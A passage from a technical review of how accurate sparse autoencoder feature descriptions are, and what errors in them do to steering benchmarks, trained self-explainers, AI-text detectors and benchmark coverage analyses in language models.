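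$$c \times 0.546 \le 0.293, \qquad c \le 0.54.$$

At least 46% of the concepts at layer 20 and at least 18% at layer 31 must therefore have dropped out at the strictest threshold. The true shares are probably higher, because these minimums assume that every discarded pair scored exactly zero. In the researchers' separate random sample of features, a threshold of 0.01 was enough to exclude about 60%. The higher average doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards one of the missing concepts.

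A stricter threshold did not always help either. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the average at layer 20 from 0.373 to 0.338, so the pairs that the higher threshold dropped had steered better, on average, than the ones it kept.

The filter does not use the descriptions, so it discards correctly described features with weak effects and keeps wrongly described ones that strongly promote some word. The gain from filtering is therefore evidence that many AxBench features affect the output too weakly, whether or not their descriptions are correct. Wrong descriptions would still lower the average score of the remaining pairs, and 0.546 out of 2 is low enough that many of those descriptions could be wrong.

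### Descriptions from human tags

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions as well as the features. They took their descriptions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts, with tags such as "baseball" and "mlb" for a post about baseball. They used 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and looked for features in Gemma 2 9B that fire on posts with a particular tag.

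For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature fires. If the share exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the feature "predicts" the tag. They then compared these predictions with the real tags, using a calibrated version of the F1 score:

$$F_1^c = \max_\tau \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + k\,FP + FN}, \qquad k = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}.$$

$TP$ is the number of tagged posts on which the feature correctly predicts the tag, $FP$ the number of untagged posts on which it predicts the tag, and $FN$ the number of tagged posts it misses. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a fixed reference share, which the researchers set to 0.001. Ordinary F1 depends on how common a tag is, so scores for common and rare tags are not comparable. The factor $k$ corrects for this by treating every tag as if it appeared on one post in a thousand.

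Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature predicts the tag for 80 of them and for 20 other posts. Its ordinary F1 is 0.80. Here $k$ is about 10, so each false alarm counts about ten times, and the calibrated score is 0.42.

This setting penalizes a tag less for being too broad for its feature than for being too narrow. A feature that fires only on posts about pitching misses many baseball posts but causes few false alarms, so "baseball" could still be its best match. This kind of error is fairly harmless for steering, since text about pitching is also about baseball. It would matter more to someone using the feature to find every post about baseball.

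To reduce chance matches, Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001. They kept the 50 best remaining pairs for each forum and layer. They adjusted these settings using steering results for seven forums at layer 32, then tested the finished method on the other four forums and on layer 17.

They steered with each feature at 20 strengths on 20 instructions and scored the answers using AxBench's ratings. With a feature for "alcohol" amplified, the model was asked to say "good evening" in French. It correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge rated this answer 1 for fluency and 2 each for concept and instruction, for an overall score of 1.5.

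For comparison, the researchers also tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia descriptions. The selected features did much better. For several forums, they matched LoRA's score from the original benchmark, though they scored below prompting. The researchers also tried Llama 3.1 8B with a public set of SAEs but could not steer it well, so the result may depend on the model or its SAEs.

### Better features, better descriptions or easier words

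Jørgensen and Hansen report that results for the random pairs largely matched the original AxBench result, so changes in procedure seem to explain little of the gain here. In the study by Arad and colleagues, such changes explained about half of the gain.

Choosing the strength separately for each feature cannot explain the gain either, because AxBench did this too. Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength "independently for every concept", although Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one strength for all features. AxBench had only five instructions to choose from, whereas the new study chose each strength using 15 instructions and tested it on the other five, repeating this over many splits. This should make the choice more reliable.

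The concepts had become easier. "Baseball" is simpler to write about and recognise than "Statements about the nature and condition of entities". This is probably why prompting also scored higher with the tags than with Neuronpedia's descriptions. LoRA might have improved with the tags too, but its score comes from the original descriptions and from different layers, so matching it is less impressive than it seems.

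Jørgensen and Hansen answer this objection with the concept rating, the only one of the three that uses the description. Steering with features scored well below prompting on this rating when they used Neuronpedia's descriptions, but most of that gap disappeared when they used the tags. If easier words had helped both methods equally, the gap would have stayed the same. This is a good argument unless prompting was so close to the maximum of 2 that it had little room to improve.

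To test the choice of features more directly, the researchers ran an ablation. They restored the old Neuronpedia descriptions of the features their method had selected, then compared these features with random ones that also had Neuronpedia descriptions. The selected features still steered better, so the new descriptions do not explain all of the improvement.

The old descriptions may still have been harmful, however. A feature that closely follows the tag "baseball" fires on passages with an obvious common subject, so an explainer that sees them will probably write something about baseball. A feature that matches no tag is more likely to be obscure and to have a vague or wrong description. By choosing features that agree with human tags, the method probably also chose features whose old descriptions were better than average. The comparison therefore controls for the source of the descriptions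 but not for their accuracy.

Removing the output-score requirement made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement came from the match with tags. At the same low threshold, Arad and colleagues had gained just 0.080 at layer 20 and 0.028 at layer 31. It is more surprising that a method based on detection selected good features for steering at all, because SAE-A, the AxBench baseline that picks the feature that best detects each concept, gained nothing in steering.

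The most likely reason is that SAE-A had to find a feature for every concept on a fixed list, including concepts for which the SAE may have no suitable feature. Jørgensen and Hansen could skip any tag without a good match and keep the best 50 pairs. They also matched features on text by many human writers, whereas SAE-A used training texts in which a feature could score well by responding to GPT-4o mini's style. Their result shows that some SAE features both detect and promote a simple concept, but it doesn't show how many of the 500 original concepts have such a feature.

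### When the judge gives a zero

A low concept rating can also be the judge's mistake. When a feature for ornithology was amplified, the model wrote that Walt Disney began life as a plain, mousey-looking bird and grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge rated the concept 0 and the other two criteria 1, so the answer scored 0 overall. A concept rating of 2 would have raised the score to $3/(1 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.2$.

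Other cases are less clear. A feature tagged "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish. One tagged "training" made it fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth. Both outputs got 0 for concept. On a sports forum, "training" means physical exercise, but the judge saw only the word itself. The judge might have rated the same text higher if given a fuller description, such as "strength training and muscle growth".

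These zeros probably lower the scores of SAEs more than those of prompting. A prompt names the concept, so the answer tends to use the word itself, while an amplified feature may produce related words that the judge doesn't connect with the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen had Danish undergraduates rate some answers and found that they generally gave higher ratings than the automated judge on some of the scores. The trial was small and gave no clear evidence that the judge is biased towards one method.

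### A filter that uses the description

Of the three approaches, only the filter from Liu and colleagues compares the original AxBench description with evidence about what the feature promotes. They ran DAFI, their agent for describing both ends of a feature, on the 500 Concept500 pairs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. A judge then used DAFI's descriptions and scores to assess whether each feature would be likely to steer towards the concept. This could catch a feature described as "tourism" that promotes something unrelated.

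They compared this filter with the output-score filter on the same steered texts and ratings, which removes the differences in procedure that complicate the 9B results. To account for how many concepts each filter discards, they measured the area under a curve of average score against coverage, the share of pairs that a filter keeps. A filter that ranks pairs at random should produce a flat line at the average for all pairs, which was 0.140. A useful filter has a higher average when it keeps only the pairs it ranks highest.

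The area for DAFI's filter was 30.5% larger than for the output-score filter and 23.2% above the unfiltered baseline. Together these figures put the output-score filter slightly below no filter at all:

$$\frac{1.232}{1.305} \approx 0.944.$$

DAFI's curve has an average height of about 0.172, and the output-score curve averages about 0.132. Liu and colleagues treat the small difference between 0.132 and 0.140 as a null result.

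They list several reasons why the output score might have helped on the 9B model and not on this one. The judge, the instructions and the rule for choosing strengths were all different. When they applied Arad and colleagues' rule to their own texts, the unfiltered average fell from 0.140 to 0.105. Some of this drop was inevitable, because AxBench's rule chooses strengths by the judge's ratings and Arad and colleagues' rule does not. Their rule also allowed strengths up to 100, while on the 2B model scores declined above a strength of 2 and repetition dominated the text from 3 upwards. If the rule has a similar effect on the 9B model, it cannot explain the higher unfiltered scores there, which leaves the judge, the instructions and the averaging as possible explanations.

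Liu and colleagues also suggest that model size matters. In the 2B model, a high output score was a less reliable sign that the text would stay fluent and follow the instruction. They did not repeat the 9B experiment, but they say their result is consistent with it. When Wang and colleagues selected features by the change in the model's confidence, they got their largest relative gain on the same 2B model and their smallest on the 9B model, so small size alone does not make filtering useless.

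Arad and colleagues had tested their filter on the 2B model by counting how many of a feature's 20 listed tokens appeared in short continuations. In both models, the average rose from between 0.5 and 0.6 without a filter to between 1.1 and 1.4 at a threshold of 0.9, and removing the same number of random features had no such effect. This count is close to what the output score already measures, and it ignores the feature's description, whereas AxBench's judge checks whether the text fits the description. The filter may therefore find features that reliably affect the 2B model's output without finding ones whose output fits their descriptions. The loss of fluency that Liu and colleagues observed could produce the same result, and separate averages for the concept and fluency ratings would help distinguish the two explanations.

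DAFI's gain is more relevant to description error because its filter can reject a mismatched pair. But the filter can also reject a feature with weak or incoherent effects, and the overall gain combines both. The gain is also small in absolute terms, since the average of 0.172 is close to the 0.16 to 0.17 that unsteered models scored on another sample of AxBench concepts.

For scale, suppose that 14% of the pairs scored 1 and the rest 0, which also gives an average of 0.140. A perfect filter would keep the successful pairs until last, and the average height of its curve would be

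$$0.14 + \int_{0.14}^{1} \frac{0.14}{c}\,dc = 0.14\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{0.14}\right) \approx 0.42.$$

Real scores are less neatly divided, so the maximum possible gain is uncertain, but it was probably much larger than the gain DAFI achieved. Either DAFI's filter misses many mismatches, or most of the low scores have another cause.

### Changing only the description

A cleaner experiment would keep the feature, the strength and the steered texts the same, and have the judge rate the concept twice, once with the old description and once with a tested output-side description. This would require little computation, since the fluency and instruction ratings could be reused. It would also need a control for vague wording, because a description like "things people talk about" would get a high concept rating on almost any text. The new description should score well on texts steered with its own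 feature and badly on texts steered with other features.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues came closest to this by testing several descriptions of the same features on the same kind of steered text. Output-side descriptions did better but still failed for most features, and the same could be true on AxBench.

The results also suggest that wrong descriptions explain less of the SAE's deficit in steering than in detection. Choosing a new feature for each description helped greatly in detection but not in steering. Arad and colleagues raised the steering average on the 9B model with a filter that ignores descriptions. The size of the difference can't be calculated from these studies, because the pairs that steer well tend to have both a strong feature and a simple, accurate description.

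## Models trained to reproduce feature descriptions

In AxBench, a wrong description lowers the score of the feature it belongs to. When researchers train a model on the same description, the error can spread further, because the model may apply what it learned to features nobody has described yet. This risk applies to trained explainers, which describe a feature from its vector alone and so can describe new features without text on which they fire.

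### From a vector to a description

Before its first layer, a language model turns each input token into a vector. Li and colleagues use this step to give the explainer a feature. Their prompts have forms such as "At layer 12, … encodes", with marker tokens on either side of the gap. They put the feature's vector in the gap, and the explainer processes it as if it were a word. Fine-tuning then raises the probability that the explainer continues with the stored description, for example "city names". The loss is

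$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v,\ell}\left[\log p_\theta\left(E_v \mid \Pi_\ell v,\ \ell\right)\right].$$

Here $v$ is a feature's vector at layer $\ell$, $E_v$ is the feature's stored description, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the explainer assigns to that description. The matrix $\Pi_\ell$ resizes the vector if the explainer's activations have a different length from those of the target model (the model the feature comes from).

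The loss is low when the explainer assigns high probability to the exact wording of the stored description, regardless of when the feature fires. If the stored description is "the word stop", an explainer that assigns more probability to "stop after a negation" has a higher loss, even if the second description is correct.

### How well the explainer matches its targets

Li and colleagues trained an explainer model on Neuronpedia's descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B features. They held out 50 features from each of 31 layers, or 1,550 in total, and evaluated the explainer's descriptions of them. GPT-4.1 mini rated how similar each description was to the one on Neuronpedia, using five levels from 0 to 1. The researchers also scored each description by simulation, which measures how well a model trained for the task can predict the feature's activations from the description. The table shows both scores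 multiplied by 100.

| Source of the description | Similarity to stored description | Simulator score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 100 | 43.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained | 77.1 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 |

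The 76.2 is an average rating, not the percentage of descriptions that were correct. When the stored description is "references to music", the judge's instructions rate "mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" at 0.75, the second-highest rating. The typical prediction was therefore about that close. To check the judge, a person chose the better prediction in each of 100 pairs. The person and the judge agreed exactly on 64 pairs and had opposite preferences on three.

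The trained explainer had a slightly higher simulator score than the descriptions it had learned from. The lead was 1.8 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 for the two scores, so chance could account for much of it.

The two measures also rank some methods differently. The instruction-tuned explainer's descriptions matched the stored ones slightly better than the base model's did, but predicted activations less well. Descriptions copied from the most similar training feature also matched better than the untrained model's but predicted activations less well, although the untrained model had the advantage of five attempts. Similarity to Neuronpedia's descriptions is therefore an unreliable measure of accuracy.

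The study's main purpose was to test whether models explain their own features better than other models do. Errors in the descriptions matter less for this comparison because all the explainers learned from the same descriptions. The researchers also found an advantage for self-explanation in tasks that use no descriptions. In one, the explainer predicted what a model would write after the researchers replaced some of that model's activations. Qwen3-8B predicted its own output exactly in 64.0% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for Qwen's output in 54.1%.

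### Random errors and systematic errors

Li and colleagues attribute the explainer's small lead to noise in the stored descriptions. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, give a similar explanation for their own results and compare it to regression, where a fitted line can be closer to the truth than the scattered points behind it. If descriptions were numbers, the one for feature $i$ would be

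$$y_i = g(v_i) + b(v_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $g(v_i)$ is the correct description, $b(v_i)$ is an error shared by similar features, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random error that averages zero. With enough data, the fitted function approaches $g + b$. The random errors cancel out, but the shared error stays.

An explainer trained to reproduce feature descriptions can be more or less accurate than its training data. Suppose that 100 features have similar vectors and that each fires on some verb only after a negation. Training pushes the probability the explainer gives each description towards that description's share among these 100. If 60 descriptions mention the negation and the other 40 are each wrong in a different way, the most probable description mentions the negation, and the explainer can be right about all 100 features. But if 60 descriptions omit the negation and 40 include it,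 the most probable description omits it, and the explainer will be wrong about all 100.

The second case is a realistic risk. The language models that wrote the stored descriptions usually received only passages on which the feature fires, so their descriptions may omit similar conditions.

Errors also cancel only if the explainer generalises across features. Pepper and colleagues froze the language model and trained only an adapter, a small function that adjusts the vector before it enters the model. Their simplest adapter, $f(v) = \alpha v + c$, has an adjustable number $\alpha$ and vector $c$, or 4,097 parameters for Llama 3.1 8B. Its loss was about 1.8 on both training features and new ones. An adapter with 16.8 million parameters reached 0.64 on the training features but 1.74 on new ones. It had apparently memorised many of the training descriptions, including any mistakes in them.

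Another of their experiments shows how readily an adapter learns a consistent trait. They converted all the training descriptions to capital letters. When they inserted the vectors at low strength, all of the adapter's descriptions were in capitals, but at high strength only 1.4% were. The capitals did little harm. The descriptions led to texts that activated the features about as often as those from a normal adapter (60.7% against 61.8%). The experiment did not test errors of meaning, such as a missing condition, but learning a consistent error of that kind would also lower the loss.

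There is some evidence that adapters trained on SAE feature descriptions learn a habit of naming the current token, which affects the meaning of their output. Pepper and colleagues applied adapters to activations from prompts such as one about the birthplace of the person who wrote *The Republic*, which the model answers with "Athens" without writing "Plato". They tested whether any of the many descriptions generated for each prompt contained the missing name. An adapter trained on Wikipedia topics succeeded on 91.0% of 500 prompts, compared with 66.4% for one trained on SAE feature descriptions, which often named the current token instead. Many SAE features do respond to single tokens, so the adapter may have learned this habit from accurate descriptions, but the habit still limits what the adapter is useful for.

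### A simulator trained on the same descriptions

Li and colleagues trained both the explainer and the simulator on Neuronpedia's descriptions. The simulator score is therefore not an independent check on the explainer, even though it uses real activations.

Suppose Neuronpedia often uses the description "the word stop" for features that activate on "stop" only when it is negated. A simulator trained on these descriptions and the matching activations could learn that the phrase implies a negation. If an explainer trained on the same descriptions then used the phrase for such a feature, the description would score well, although a person would take it to mean every "stop". A correct description in less familiar wording might score worse.

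This could bias the comparison between 45.1 and 43.3 in either direction. If the simulator's training data included the held-out descriptions, it probably scored them too high, and the explainer's real lead is larger. If the simulator instead gives higher scores to typical Neuronpedia phrases, the explainer may lead because it learned to use the most typical phrase for each kind of feature. The untrained model is more clearly at a disadvantage, because it never learned Neuronpedia's style.

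Using an independent simulator would not remove the score's other limits. Simulation scoring favours recall, as EleutherAI pointed out, so the score would reveal little about whether an explainer had learned the missing condition. Li and colleagues also define a feature's activation as the dot product of its vector with a token's activations, whereas the SAE's own output depends on the encoder and is zero on most tokens. A description could therefore predict the dot product better than the SAE's output, or the reverse.

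### One hundred predictions rated zero

Li and colleagues also examined 100 of the explainer's predictions that the judge had rated zero. They traced 43.5% of these ratings to stored descriptions that were ambiguous or wrong, and 11% to mistakes by the judge. Another 18% involved features that fire extremely rarely, and about 27% were other errors by the explainer. In one case, a feature fired on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia described it as "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", while the explainer correctly described it as firing on phrases that express contrast.

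The researchers count only the 27% as genuine errors by the explainer. But wrong descriptions of rare features are also errors, so the explainer was at fault in about 45% of the cases.

The 43.5% is not an estimate of how many Neuronpedia descriptions are poor, because the audit covered only complete disagreements. Since the average rating was 76.2 out of 100, at most 23.8% of the predictions can have been rated zero. If the 100 cases are typical of that group, the poor descriptions in it make up at most

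$$0.435 \times 0.238 \approx 10\%$$

of the held-out features.

The overall error rate could still be higher than 10%. Some predictions rated 0.25 or 0.5 probably also had poor reference descriptions. If the explainer has learned a systematic error from Neuronpedia, its prediction will match the flawed description and get a high rating. An audit of zero ratings will therefore miss systematic errors, which are the ones a trained explainer is most likely to learn.

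### Adding evidence from activations

A test like generative accuracy, which checks whether texts written from a description activate the feature, needs no simulator. Pepper and colleagues used such a test on several sets of SAEs, including some from the interpretability company Goodfire. The table gives the percentage of generated texts that activated the feature at all.

| Model and SAE | Stored description | Best of stored description and five paraphrases | Best adapter |
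|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 36.6 | 41.1 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Goodfire | 50.8 | 56.1 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 32.6 | 39.1 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Goodfire | 50.0 | 60.4 | 69.7 |

For some features, the adapter's description was much better than Goodfire's. Goodfire gave 51 different features the description "The assistant should complete a code snippet". For one of them, only 2% of the texts written from that description activated the feature, compared with 100% of those written from the adapter's description, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code".

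Part of the adapter's advantage comes from using real activations to select among its descriptions. For each feature, the researchers generated six descriptions by inserting the vector at different strengths and kept the one whose texts activated the feature most often. They then tested that description on new texts so that a lucky first result would not raise the score. The paraphrases went through the same selection but all had roughly the same meaning, whereas the adapter's descriptions could differ in substance, which gave the researchers a wider range to choose from.

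The advantage also depends on the test. On detection, the best adapter for Llama Scope only tied with the stored descriptions, at an F1 score of 0.722. At 70 billion parameters, the adapters did better on detection as well, with up to 0.760 against 0.701 for the paraphrases. But the researchers selected descriptions separately for each test, and the best description often differed between tests. For one feature, the best description for detection was "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology", the best for generating text was "Windows operating system release history and timeline", and each did very badly on the other test.

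SAEExplainer shows more clearly what imitation achieves by itself, because He and colleagues first trained it on Neuronpedia's descriptions and added feedback from activations later. They evaluated each stage on Llama 3.1 8B with the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which a description passes if texts that fit it activate the feature more strongly than unrelated texts do. The first round of feedback raised the pass rate by 20.3 points, and a second raised it to 68.0%. Imitation alone must therefore have scored below 47.7%, while Neuronpedia's own descriptions scored 49.0%. These figures are too close to separate reliably with 300 test features, but they give no sign that imitation improved on the descriptions it was trained on.

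After imitation training, the explainer described one feature as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from that description strongly activated the feature. The final description, after the feedback, mentioned the building, commissioning and cancellation of ships, particularly those of the Royal Navy, and all of the texts written from it strongly activated the feature. On this measure, the finished explainer outscored Neuronpedia's default descriptions by 20.2 to 28.8 points (95% interval).

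The feedback may also make descriptions too narrow. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidate descriptions per feature from two to ten, the final descriptions became better at producing texts that activate the feature but worse at predicting its effect on the model's output. The researchers suggest that choosing among more candidates favours specific triggers over a feature's wider meaning.

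### Filtering the descriptions first

Another approach is to remove poor descriptions before training. *SAEVerbalizer*, from August 2026, began by inspecting 200 random features from layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's description was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the 200 features had both a clear pattern and an accurate description.

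This check used a random sample, unlike the audit of zero ratings, so it supports an estimate for the whole SAE. By Wilson's formula, 8% to 17% of the features have both a clear pattern and an accurate description. Among features with a clear pattern, 35% to 63% have inaccurate descriptions. The figures cover a single SAE, and the paper does not mention a second rater. The researchers looked only at passages that activate each feature, so they may have accepted some descriptions that are too broad.

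They then filtered the descriptions in two stages, using a Qwen3 model as the judge. It scored from 1 to 5 how specific each description was and how consistent the role of the marked tokens was across examples. It also judged which examples matched the description.

| Stage | Examples | Minimum for both scores | Minimum share of matching examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | up to 12 | 3 | 75% |
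| Second, for training | up to 8 | 4 | 87.5% |
| Second, for the strictest test sets | up to 8 | 5 | 87.5% |

The specificity score should remove vague descriptions such as "important words", but "the word stop" could still pass.

The paper does not state what share of descriptions the filter removed, but the sizes of the training sets allow a rough estimate. The SAE at layer 31 has about 262,000 features and yielded at least 12,000 but fewer than 24,000 training pairs. Including the 2,200 pairs set aside for testing, between 14,200 and 26,200 features passed the filter. That is 5% to 10% of the dictionary if the researchers filtered all of it, which roughly matches the hand check of the same SAE. At layer 16, at least 19% passed.

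The researchers did not train a second explainer on unfiltered descriptions, so the benefit of filtering is unknown. Their best explainer, trained on 48,000 filtered pairs, agreed with the reference description for 52.3% of test features that met the training standard and 56.1% of those that met the strictest one. The same model without training agreed for less than 2% of features in both groups. The judge counted a broader or narrower concept as agreement, so "the word stop" would agree with "stop after don't". This measure therefore cannot show whether filtering makes descriptions less broad. The researchers also say that agreement does not establish correctness.

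In some hand-picked cases, the explainer's description was more precise than Neuronpedia's. For a feature that always fired most strongly on "forever", Neuronpedia's description was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the explainer's was "forever". One would expect this if some errors in the training data cancel out, but selected examples do not show how often it happens.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) used a looser filter on feature descriptions when training a model to answer questions about activations. The researchers kept features whose descriptions had a detection score above 80%, which left about 15,000 of the first 20,000 at each layer and about 45,000 in total. They also created about 180,000 yes-or-no questions about the features. Training on this data made the model much better at describing its own SAE features, but it did not surpass the GPT-5 mini baseline, and the researchers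 left the data out of their final training mix. They did not test cleaner descriptions for comparison, so the experiment does not show whether errors in the descriptions limited the model's performance.

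## Descriptions in text detectors and dataset analyses

Some tools use feature descriptions only to explain a result, while others use them to produce it. A classifier that adds up feature values to decide whether an AI wrote a text would give the same verdicts even if every description were wrong, but the reasons it shows the user would be false. Wrong descriptions are a bigger problem for an analysis that counts or searches features by description, because they can change its conclusion.

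### A detector that gives reasons

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, from October 2026, describes a classifier of this kind. Its purpose is to let a teacher or a journal editor see why the detector flagged a text. The researchers use SAEs at four layers of Gemma 2 2B. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite writes a description of each feature from ten documents, then uses it to guess how strongly 50 documents activate the feature. The description's score $s_i$ is the rank correlation between the guesses and the real levels. The detector uses only features whose score reaches a threshold $\tau$:

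$$p(\text{AI}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i\,:\,s_i \ge \tau} \beta_i h_i\Big).$$

Here $h_i$ is the feature's highest activation in the document, $\beta_i$ is a learned weight, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability.

The formula uses a description's score but not its wording, so poor descriptions can still lower accuracy by causing useful features to be removed. With off-the-shelf SAEs and a threshold of 0.7, the share of AI texts caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 81.8% to 61.3% on one test set. With SAEs tuned on text from the detection task, the share stayed at 89%.

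The interface shows a card for each of the most influential features, with its description, score, contribution to the verdict, and frequency in human and AI training texts. In a detector for peer reviews, one card would read "activates on the word 'potential'". That feature fired in 92,929 AI documents and 15,012 human ones.

Suppose a feature described as firing on the word "potential" fired only on phrases like "potential applications". A reviewer accused of using AI would read that the word itself counted against them, and might reply that human reviewers write "potential" all the time. The reply would be true but irrelevant, because the detector ignores most of those uses. The interface also highlights the words on which each feature fires, so a careful user might notice an occurrence of "potential" without a highlight. If the text used the word only once, the user would have no other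 occurrence to compare.

### Testing the reasons

The researchers acknowledge that their descriptions tend to have better recall than precision. In an informal check, they had language models turn some of the descriptions into regular expressions and compared the matches with the places where the features fired. About half of the descriptions were near-perfect, with an F1 score of at least 99.5 out of 100, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

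The paper doesn't report how many features were checked, how they were chosen or how large the errors were. A regular expression can capture "the word 'thorough'" but not "positive feedback or evaluation terms", so the check may have favoured features that are easy to describe. On the other hand, a badly written expression could make a good description look too broad.

The paper nevertheless concludes, mainly from two rewriting experiments, that its descriptions have high precision and recall. In the first, the researchers took 500 human and 500 AI documents from each of two datasets. Gemini read the description of one active feature at a time and rewrote the document to remove only that feature. If the description is right, the detector's output should change about as much as it does when the researchers set the feature to zero.

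For peer reviews, the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.69 to 0.81 across features and went in the same direction for 89% to 99% of features. For general text, the correlation was 0.36 to 0.62 and the direction matched for only 60% to 81% of features, where guessing would match about half. Wrong descriptions are only one possible reason for the mismatches. For example, a rewrite can't remove every full stop, and it also changes features it was not meant to change.

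This experiment can expose a description that is wrong or too narrow, but an overly broad one would likely pass. Suppose a feature activates only on "don't stop" but is described as activating on "stop". If Gemini removes every "stop" from a text, it also removes every "don't stop", and the feature no longer activates, as predicted. The results therefore support the claim about recall but not the one about precision.

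In the second experiment, Gemini received a list of the features that contributed most to the detector's verdict and tried to make AI-written documents pass as human-written. Within three rounds, it succeeded with 60%, 22% and 97% of the peer reviews for three versions of the detector. The researchers see this as a sign that the lists are fairly complete. But the prompt also included passages that strongly activated each feature, so Gemini could have succeeded by imitating or avoiding those passages even if the descriptions were poor.

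### Giving up accuracy for an explanation

An agent is an AI system that works in steps and can call external tools, such as a market-data service. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes to predict, before each step, whether an agent needs a tool and how risky its next tool call will be. Their main probes used SAE features, but probes on the raw activations were more accurate. The raw-activation probe for whether a tool was needed scored 81.8% in GPT-OSS 20B and 81.0% in Gemma 3 27B, while the SAE probe scored 75.3% and 71.4%.

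They kept the SAE version, despite a loss of 6 to 10 percentage points in accuracy, because an operator can inspect named features after something goes wrong. The descriptions therefore matter more than in most classifiers, since they are this version's main advantage.

Tatsat and Shater had a language model write short descriptions of a few features from the examples that activated each one most strongly, and used Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check. This is safer than treating Neuronpedia's descriptions as ground truth, but both descriptions of a feature may omit the same condition for its activation if Neuronpedia's also came from the strongest examples.

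The researchers also set the highest-ranked features to zero. In GPT-OSS, removing ten features reversed 4 of 10 decisions, while in Gemma removing 200 reversed only one. This test measures how much the probe relies on the features, regardless of how they are described. The Gemma result also suggests that the explanations would account for little of the probe's behavior even if every description were perfect. An operator who reads that the top features include "numerical data: quantities, years" learns about a tiny part of a probe that uses 2,000 features.

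### Counting what a benchmark leaves out

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use descriptions to reach conclusions. They run a benchmark's questions through a model and average each feature's activation over the tokens of each question. The coverage of feature $c$ in benchmark $b$ is

$$\chi_{b,c} = \frac{\sum_{i \in b} \tilde{s}_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'}\sum_{i \in b} \tilde{s}_{c',i}},$$

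where $\tilde{s}_{c,i}$ is the average activation on question $i$ and $K$ is the number of features. A value of 1 means average coverage, and a feature with a value close to zero counts as "missing". With Llama 3.1 8B, 314 features were missing from all ten benchmarks in the main suite, and nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30% of the features. Gemini 2.5 Flash then read the descriptions of the missing features and picked out concepts that each benchmark ought to cover.

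A feature's silence is evidence of a gap only if its description is precise. Counting questions instead of activation strength makes the error easy to calculate. If $D$ is the set of questions that match the description and $F$ the set on which the feature fires, then

$$\frac{|F|}{|D|} = \frac{|F \cap D|/|D|}{|F \cap D|/|F|} = \frac{\text{precision of the description}}{\text{recall of the description}}.$$

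Given the earlier figures for the "don't stop" feature, an analysis that relied on the description "the word stop" would find only 4% of the questions that contain the word. If it relied on "stop after don't" instead, its count would be 60% too high.

In a small benchmark, an overly broad description can cause an analysis to miss a concept entirely. If 20 questions contain "stop" and each has a 4% chance of activating the feature, there is a 44% chance ($0.96^{20}$) that none of them does. The benchmark would then appear never to use the word.

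Looking for silent features can also produce a list of mostly false gaps, even when most descriptions are good. Suppose that 1,000 features have descriptions relevant to a benchmark, and that the benchmark includes 950 of the described concepts and lacks the other 50. If 10% of the features for those 950 concepts stay silent because their descriptions are too broad or wrong, the analysis will report 145 gaps, of which 95 are false.

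Shared descriptions cause a similar problem. If five features all have the description "plural nouns" and a benchmark activates only the one for algebra, the analysis will list plural nouns as missing four times and as covered once. Counting a concept as missing only if every feature with that description is inactive would fix this case, but not cases where the wording differs slightly. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that the full dictionary contains poor and nearly duplicate concepts, which they say can make the distributions noisier. But overly broad descriptions also bias the analysis towards false gaps.

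Some of the published gaps look like errors in feature descriptions. According to the Gemma 2 2B results, LogicBench, a test of logical reasoning, lacks "phrases that indicate conditions or states related to certainty or necessity". For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the concepts listed as missing from the whole suite include "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", although the suite contains MATH, a large collection of competition problems. The mathematics feature may respond to worked solutions, while the analysis looks at questions. If so, the description should have mentioned worked solutions.

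### Checking the gaps

Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the questions, and the scores barely changed. This shows that the scores don't depend on a few questions, but it doesn't test the descriptions, which were the same every time. The researchers also analysed Llama's results with an SAE from Gemma 2 2B and found similar themes, though not the same individual concepts. This is a better check because the two SAEs have separate descriptions, but both sets could still be too broad.

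Searching the benchmark's text tests a gap more directly. In MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, low coverage of "Cuba" together with "invasions or military conflict" suggested that the Cuban Missile Crisis was missing, and a similar pair of descriptions suggested that the Arab Spring was missing. A keyword search and a manual review found no questions on either event. Both predictions were correct, but the researchers give no success rate for a random sample of gaps.

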